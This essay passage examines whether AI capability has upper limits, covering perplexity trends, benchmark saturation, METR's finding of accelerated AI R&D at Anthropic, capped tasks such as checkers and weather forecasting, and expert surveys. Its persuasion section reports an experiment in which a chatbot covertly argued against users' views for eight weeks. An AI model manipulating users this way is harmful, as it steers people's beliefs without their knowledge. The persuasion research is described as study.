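Code is easier to predict than most prose, because brackets have to close and the same names recur. GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 can therefore be far below DeepMind's supposedly irreducible 1.69 without breaking a limit. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 546 domains of English and code, because a single held-out collection mixes different kinds of language. Each kind has its own irreducible error.

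Log-perplexity also depends on how developers split text into tokens. If "chocolate" is one token and its probability is 10%, it adds 2.3 to the total. If another system splits it into three tokens whose probabilities multiply to 10%, the total is the same, but the average per token is only 0.77, even though the model has predicted the word equally well. A log-perplexity therefore means little unless we know the test text and how it was split, and we can't tell from a fit on another dataset how close OpenAI's models are to the floor for this code.

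OpenAI's own models may not be fully comparable either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), mentions a concern that the series does not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from the same code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91, and some real progress would not show up in the scores.

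With that caveat, Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The scores then improved from GPT-5.3 onward, falling sharply by GPT-6.2 and further for an unreleased model. Someone who had looked only at this measure in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the scores of OpenAI's models could fall no further.

OpenAI's models still improved greatly during those flat years. Most of the gains came from reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. This reasoning does not lower log-perplexity, so most of the progress did not show up in that measure.

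Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress happens outside pre-training, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, as measured by log-perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models. About half of the progress therefore came from something other than better prediction of text. Ivanov doesn't know whether the same share holds for the leading companies' private models.

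Toby Ord has questioned whether the drop in 2026 is as large as it looks. Newer models train on more code, so a test made of code may exaggerate their general improvement. Ivanov's result hardly changed when he measured log-perplexity on web pages instead of code, which is somewhat reassuring, but he did not test OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. The improvement is probably real, but its exact size is less certain.

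Pachocki thinks that another wave of advances in pre-training could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He guesses that new abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not present that range as a floor. Little theory supports this guess because, as Yudkowsky remarked about the series, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

### Predictions of a plateau

People have been predicting an end to this progress for years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. Marcus mainly complained that the models reasoned unreliably, and that criticism stayed true much longer than the claim in his title.

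In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI made a more precise prediction, that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they estimated the stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032. They did so partly because developers could filter web pages better and train on the same text more than once.

The debate over a "scaling wall" peaked in November 2024. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from larger pre-training runs had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that there was no wall. At a conference in December, Sutskever said that pre-training as people knew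 it would end because the internet could supply only a limited amount of training data.

Later that month OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model. It scored 75.7% on François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, where GPT-4o had scored about 5%. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a general acceleration that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The people who warned of a wall were right that OpenAI's pre-training would improve little for a while, as the log-perplexity series now confirms. Any of them who concluded from this that AI progress as a whole had stalled were wrong.

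The stall in pre-training may not have been a limit either. Orion became GPT-4.5, which was larger than GPT-4 and, according to Mowshowitz, reached a log-perplexity similar to that of GPT-5.5, a much later model. Scaling up evidently still helped, but applying trial-and-error training to existing models was a better use of money at the time. Raschka says pre-training never reached a plateau and was just boring. He would still like to see scores plotted against computing power, because a chart by date doesn't show how much computing power each gain took.

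Running out of human text could still matter. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly with data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and the real world. But good human data may be harder to replace in fields where no program can check the results.

### Tests that run out of room

In January 2025, Long Phan and colleagues introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, and the best model in their paper got 8% right. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. Scores also rose on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% about a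 year later.

On both tests, the odds of success rose about thirtyfold. The exam's starting score was low partly because its makers rejected questions that models of the time could answer. Tool use also keeps the two exam scores from being fully comparable. The freelance projects are better evidence of broad ability, since their results have to satisfy a client.

Scores like these have to level off soon, even if the models keep improving, because they can't exceed 100%. The practical maximum can be lower when the answer key contains errors. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. A model that gave the correct answers to those questions would lose marks. The exam's makers have since issued a smaller, refined version.

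When the best systems score near a test's maximum but keep improving on harder tests, the test has become too easy to measure their progress. If the models had reached a limit, their scores would also stop rising on harder tests where many marks remained. People who follow a single test can easily miss this difference. Several popular tests of school and university knowledge stopped being informative in 2024, and some readers mistook the flat scores for a plateau in AI.

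Epoch AI's index partly avoids this problem by combining many tests. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test, much as chess ratings come from who beats whom. When every strong model passes an easy test, that test stops affecting their ranking, which then depends on harder tests. Such an index can keep rising as long as people can write harder tests.

Tests that measure ability beyond the human level are difficult to write. The exam needs questions whose answers some expert already knows, and the Remote Labor Index uses a professional's work as its standard. A perfect score on either would not show whether the system was slightly or vastly better than the experts. Open research problems have no maximum score, but they are hard to turn into a scale because nobody knows how difficult a problem is until someone solves it.

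### Is progress speeding up?

The best outside evidence about the current pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

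Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

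METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The tasks mostly had clear answers, so the result may not extend to messier work.

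In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind had said that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, the news site Decrypt reported, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

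The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the October report if "major" means faster progress than before. But AI could be doing a large share of the work while the pace stays the same, if the research has become harder about as fast as AI's contribution has grown. The situation may also have changed within weeks, or a chief executive may describe progress more generously in an interview than a technical report does.

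The reports on Anthropic and DeepMind could both be accurate, because the companies use different indices and may have automated different parts of their research. METR had access to a company's internal data and was not paid by that company, so its finding deserves more weight than either company's account of itself. Still, 1.4 may be a better guide than 1.9 to the field as a whole. Even DeepMind's figures show steady growth, and neither company's record shows the slowdown that a nearby ceiling would eventually cause.

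### What a ceiling would look like in the data

Acceleration is weaker evidence against a ceiling than it seems. On a logistic curve, which rises towards a fixed maximum, yearly gains keep growing until capability reaches half that maximum. A field could therefore speed up every year and still be only one doubling away from its limit. The record does rule out any ceiling below what systems have already done.

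A slowdown would show that a ceiling was near only if it persisted while developers kept adding resources. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much, and algorithms need a third as much computing for the same result. Together, these changes multiply effective compute by 11.25, which the researchers round down to ten.

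At that rate, three years without progress would mean that a thousandfold increase in effective compute had produced no improvement. If this happened at several companies using different methods, on difficult tests where higher scores were still possible, it would be strong evidence of a limit on current methods of building AI. Genewein and colleagues think such a limit could appear by the end of the decade, though they consider continued growth just as possible. A limit on intelligence itself would be harder to establish, because a new method could restart progress, as reasoning models did within weeks of the scaling-wall debate.

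## Tasks where more intelligence stops helping

Even if new methods kept making AI more capable for ever, the extra capability would stop helping with some tasks. A bright ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses as well as any machine ever will, because correct play is easy to learn and never loses. That ceiling comes from the game, so we can't infer from it how the child and the machine would compare at physics.

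More intelligence can stop helping with a task for several reasons. In a game, someone may already have found the best possible play. An outcome may be partly random, so that even the best forecaster is often wrong, or the facts that decide it may be missing from the evidence. The answer may also depend on experiments that take time. Suppose one of 1,000 compounds works and each test takes a month. Testing them one by one in random order takes about 500 months on average. A chemist who can narrow the list to ten needs five or six months on average, and a perfect guesser still needs one month to confirm the guess. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts such delays among the limits on the returns to intelligence.

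### Games with a perfect score

In 2007, after work that began in 1989, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved checkers, which has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions. They showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Some of their programs worked backward from finished games to compute the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces. Others searched forward from the opening until every line of play that mattered reached a position with a known result.

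No future player, however intelligent, can beat a program that follows the solution to checkers. Marion Tinsley, the long-time world champion, had come close to that ceiling without any proof, losing fewer than ten games in about forty years. More intelligence could still help a player win more often than the program does against weaker opponents, by setting traps that lead them into mistakes.

Chess has about $10^{44}$ positions, far too many for Schaeffer's method, although databases of perfect play cover every position with up to seven pieces. The best programs draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments make them start from openings that favour one side. These draws suggest that chess is also a draw with perfect play and that the programs are close to perfect. A perfect player that won one game in twenty against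 the best program and drew the rest would score 52.5%, a lead of only about 17 Elo points. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but the best programs' ratings may have little room left to rise.

Draws between similar programs are weak evidence, though, because the programs may share blind spots. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then learned its trick of slowly encircling a group of stones and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. A perfect player would not lose like that, so KataGo, though well above the human level, was still some distance from the ceiling.

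### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

For over half a century, most meteorologists have believed that nobody can forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, small errors doubled every five days, and extrapolation gave a limit of about two weeks.

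The standard formula for chaotic systems, which Ganguly also uses, shows how measurement errors limit a forecast. Leaving out a constant, the time $T$ for which a forecast stays useful is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in the initial measurements, $\delta$ is the largest error a user can accept, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days.

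In this formula, better measurements always add some time. But Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather forecasts have a limit that better measurements can't remove, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose removing the errors at one scale adds five days to a forecast, and each finer scale adds half as much as the one before. Removing the errors at every scale would then add ten days in total, however good the instruments or the forecaster. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Later simulations changed the estimated limit only modestly, to about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

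Vonich and Hakim, of the University of Washington, tested the limit of weather prediction with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind machine-learning model trained on past weather to forecast the global atmosphere in six-hour steps.

1. They ran GraphCast from the best available record of the atmosphere at a given time.
2. They compared its forecast with the weather that followed.
3. They calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again, many times over.

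They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the worst case improved by 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the errors such records normally contain, so the adjusted states could plausibly have been closer to the truth.

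Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing what the weather did next. At most, the experiment shows that a good starting state exists. A starting state chosen this way may also work for the wrong reason, by cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the improved states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, on the fourth day, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day.

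Vonich and Hakim's next paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthens this worry. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced it by 87%. A good fit therefore can't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong, and with enough freedom to adjust, the method may just be memorising the answer. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit in the atmosphere.

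Tiny errors also grow too slowly in most AI weather models, so these models lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute this to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that uses one-hour steps, error growth is closer to that in physics-based simulations, but forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. A model that lacks the butterfly effect can therefore make excellent forecasts but still be poor evidence of how long the real atmosphere stays predictable.

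Vonich and Hakim had anticipated this objection. Their long forecasts matched real weather, so they suggested that small-scale errors may influence large weather patterns less than the theory assumes. But they made those forecasts with hindsight, which weakens this reply. The case against the two-week limit is now weaker than it looked in 2025.

Forecasters can also predict more than two weeks ahead by predicting less. Some parts of the climate system, such as ocean temperatures, change slowly and influence the average weather for weeks. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trained an AI model to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather. The model roughly matched the leading European physics-based system and did better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. This is progress on a different task, because the model doesn't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next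 month.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

Nobody has equations for family life like those for the atmosphere. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested how well 160 teams could predict families' outcomes, using a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families from a child's birth. The organisers gave the teams thousands of facts about each family up to the child's ninth year, along with some of the families' outcomes at age 15, and asked them to predict the outcomes for the other families. These outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship, whether the family faced eviction, whether a parent lost a job, and whether a parent took job training.

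The organisers scored each set of predictions with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is what happened to family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average in the training data. A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores about 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for job loss, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). A score of 0.19 means that the typical error was only 10% smaller than it would have been from guessing the average. The best entries did only modestly better than a simple formula with four variables.

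Forecasters can get scores this low even when they have missed nothing. About 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk and the other half a 10% risk, and chance decides the rest. A forecaster who knew every family's exact risk would have an $R^2$ below 0.03, even though some families have five times the risk of others. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* also notes that $R^2$ is hard to compare between common and rare outcomes.

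Missing facts also lower the scores. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) points to shocks that families suffered in the several years between the data and the outcomes, which the data could not include. For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study at length and concluded that the sources of unpredictability they found may apply broadly.

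More computing has not helped much so far. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the child ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even for the most predictable, the elaborate models usually did little better than a very simple method.

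This is good evidence that standard methods have little more to extract from this dataset, but weaker evidence of a ceiling on predicting lives. Cantrell and colleagues worked with only 2,121 families, having set the other half aside for a later check, and they used standard tools available when they began. With thousands of facts about so few families, a program can easily fit coincidences instead of real patterns, and records of millions of families might reveal more. Better information might help more than a better program. A neighbour who knew that a parent had just fallen ill could predict the family's next year better than any analysis of a survey from six years earlier.

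### How far talk can move people

Successful persuasion depends on another person, who may refuse to change their mind. In *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, the researcher Anders Sandberg wrote, "Maybe social manipulation is not a tractable task." Two sets of experiments from 2026 bear on this possibility and at first seem to conflict.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and people persuaded others in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56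 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses. Most of them returned for a second round after a coaching programme that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
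| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13 to 14 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

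Human experts were therefore not at the ceiling, but the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

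This suggests diminishing returns. Tripling the number of claims added about 4 points. Tripling it again might add another 4 if the pattern held, but a six-message conversation would then contain over 5,000 words, which take most people more than 20 minutes to read. The reader's time and patience would soon limit this strategy, however intelligent the writer. Persuaders within the same human group typically differed by less than a point, so skill also made less difference than one might expect. The experiments can't rule out that a more intelligent system might find a more persuasive way to use 50 words.

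The effects had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied AI persuasion in conversations where users hadn't asked for a debate. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

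Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of attitudes, covert persuasion had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned. When it did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave it more openings saw the arguments more than twice as often as others but were no more persuaded. The timing favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many covert messages were days or weeks old by the final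 survey. Among users whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening within a day of that survey, the covert effect was nearly three times the average, but still under a third of the open conversation's effect.

The two results are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion when the persuader had people's attention, while Velez and colleagues found that a persuader could do little without it. More intelligence would not make people talk about basic income more often, and a chatbot that kept raising the subject would arouse suspicion. Even the restrained chatbot in the second study struck users as slightly more biased, and they were less willing to keep using it. But the researchers gave it only a cautious instruction and no special training in persuasion, so their result shows the limits of that approach only. A company that controlled what its chatbot recommended on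 every subject would have other ways to influence people.

### What a low ceiling leaves open

Velez and colleagues point out that even effects as small as the ones they found could matter in a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and therefore the presidency, in 2000 by 537 votes out of about six million.

Small advantages also add up when someone can use them repeatedly. Suppose a trader correctly predicts whether a price will rise or fall 51% of the time, and wins or loses the same amount on each bet. Those predictions would score only 0.0004 on the scale of the Fragile Families Challenge. Yet the trader has about a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 independent bets, and about a 98% chance after 10,000. Someone who predicts slightly better than everyone else can therefore profit greatly even when outcomes are almost entirely unpredictable.

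Some accepted limits also turn out to apply only to one method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting the weather purely from past records would take about $10^{30}$ years of data. Today's AI models learned to do it from about 40 years. The estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today and copies what happened next. Neural networks instead learn how the atmosphere changes from one step to the next, and can apply what they learned in one region to another. The old calculation may have been roughly right about searching for near-identical days, but people took it as a reason to doubt any forecast based on data alone. The checkers result is much safer because the proof covers every possible player.

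A ceiling on one task also doesn't limit general capability. If people have already reached the ceiling on three tasks out of ten, a machine can't surpass them on those three but may far surpass them on the other seven. It may also find another way to achieve the goal behind a capped task. For example, a city that can't predict which families will face eviction can still prevent many evictions by offering emergency money to any family that falls behind on rent.

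## What AI researchers believe about upper limits

The Capability Caution Principle starts from the claim that there is no consensus about upper limits. In 2017 Conn reported that some experts expected human-level or even superhuman AI within a couple of decades, while others thought nobody would ever build it. Researchers have since surveyed thousands of their colleagues, but mostly about when they expect advances in AI. A distant date doesn't imply belief in an upper limit, because a person can expect slow progress without expecting it to stop.

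### The largest survey

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before to take a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) analyses the answers of the 2,778 people who responded, 15% of those the invitation reached. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues call this "high-level machine intelligence", and it is a stricter standard than AGI. They asked smaller groups of about 300 what would happen afterwards. The table compares the results with those of two earlier rounds.

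| Typical answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with an even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people 2 years later | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people 30 years later | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that it does so within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |

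The expected date for human-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but the typical answers about what would come next stayed the same. Researchers apparently became no more confident that machines would go far beyond the human level.

The 30-year question about vastly better machines comes closest to measuring belief in a ceiling. But the 40% chance that the typical respondent gave to such machines not arriving in that time combines the possibility of a ceiling with the possibility of slow progress. Two researchers could both answer 30% to the question for different reasons. One might think it 70% likely that a ceiling lies just above the human level. The other might be sure there is no such ceiling, but think it 70% likely that machines will need a century to get far past people.

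The typical answers also hide wide disagreement. The 2016 survey described the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked how likely it was to be broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 12% of respondents said "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". If people had picked answers at random, each option would have drawn about 20%. The median answer in 2023 was still "about even".

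A few respondents may have believed in a low ceiling, since some wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked for a date. Grace and colleagues entered these answers as 100 million years to include them in the calculations. That is reasonable for a forecast of dates, but it treats a belief that machines will never reach the level in question as a belief that they will reach it very late.

### How wording changes the answers

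Grace and colleagues asked another group a very similar question about when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The even-chance date was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. One would expect the dates to be close, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ, but the people asked about occupations had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about concrete cases may have made full automation seem harder.

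The form of the question also affected the forecasts. When respondents named the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task, their answers put that date 17 years away. When others gave probabilities for fixed years, their answers put it 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns of anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. If a change of wording can double the forecast wait for a fairly well-defined milestone, answers about something as vague as "vastly better" machines could be at least as sensitive to how the question is asked.

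The respondents' forecasts about mathematics have already failed. They expected it to take 27 years, until about 2050, before AI had an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Anthropic's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis settled one of them in November 2026. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, respondents chose computer and mathematical work more often than any other category.

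These errors weaken any argument that starts from what most experts in 2023 thought AI would be unable to do for decades. They are errors about dates, though, and don't show that the same people misjudge ceilings.

### Doubts about current methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a panel's report on the future of AI research (AAAI (2025)). Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes the accompanying survey of 475 researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The question covered more than large language models, although the article presents the result as a verdict on them.

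"Dead end" overstates what the respondents said. A researcher could expect scaling alone to fail and still think that today's models, with some new ingredient, will lead to AGI. The same researcher might also expect another kind of program to go far beyond AGI. Of the possible limits on Ord's list, the respondents were predicting a limit on the algorithmic paradigm, which would no longer apply once someone found a better paradigm.

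The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists what the panel thought was missing, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events. The panel worked from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025, as reasoning models were arriving. The models' success counts against the 76% only if trial-and-error training was a "current approach" rather than the kind of new method the sceptics had in mind.

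About two-thirds of the survey respondents worked in universities, which may have made the result more sceptical. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They agreed that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading companies. The interviews included only nine academics and eleven current or former company researchers, too few to show how large that divide is in the whole field. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, many because they had published or attended workshops on related topics, so probably few of them found the whole subject silly.

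### The newest forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, regularly surveys a fixed group of 339 experts (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The experts include 119 people who work on AI policy and 68 economists, so their views are not just those of AI researchers. The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

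Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers to a two-part question, collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026. Panelists gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, then said when this would happen if it does. To count as AGI, a system must outperform 90% of human professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

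The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will ever arrive. If it does, experts put the chance that it comes by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying the medians, a rough shortcut, suggests overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates. The superforecasters' median probability was also 80%, and they put the chance of arrival by 2047 at 50% if AGI arrives at all.

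This form of question is better for studying ceilings because people who think AGI will never come don't have to invent a date. A ceiling below the level of skilled professionals can account for at most 20 percentage points of the median expert's forecast. The true share is probably smaller, since those 20 points also cover wars, bans, capable systems that cost too much, and a panel that can't agree on what it sees. The question doesn't measure how far the experts think machines could surpass professionals.

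The institute has also had trouble with wording. In an earlier round, it asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the probability of the scenario. *Introducing LEAP* records the correction, which followed criticism from the blogger titotal. The two numbers can be very different. A panelist certain that exactly 23% of colleagues would choose that scenario would answer 23%, while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it.

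The institute questions the same people repeatedly, so it can tell whether a shift in the results comes from people changing their minds or from different people answering. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity counts as 8, agriculture as 9 and the rise of humans as 10. Among experts who answered both times, the average rating rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. Most panelists' expectations changed little over those nine months, despite rapid progress in AI.

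Some of their short-term forecasts were too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of 15, so the result could have been partly luck. But the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests.

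In earlier decades, forecasters more often overestimated progress. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, observed that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", regardless of when they are made. The 2023 AI Impacts survey's date of 2047 and the forecasting panel's date of 2050 were both 24 years away at the time. This could be a coincidence, since the 2016 AI Impacts survey gave a date 45 years away, but it is a reason not to treat the dates as careful calculations.

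### Warnings and dates from prominent researchers

Some of the field's best-known researchers expect events to move much faster than the median respondent does. The September warning by Hinton, Bengio and others had 22 authors, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems are on track to do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They think years of progress could then fit into months, and that machines could quickly surpass human experts in most fields.

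Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. In one calculation, progress becomes ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, but only if research keeps producing gains at past rates and no other bottleneck appears. That result is compatible with a ceiling high enough not to interfere during those months. The researchers are therefore warning about speed and about machines more capable than experts, but they are not predicting that capability will rise forever.

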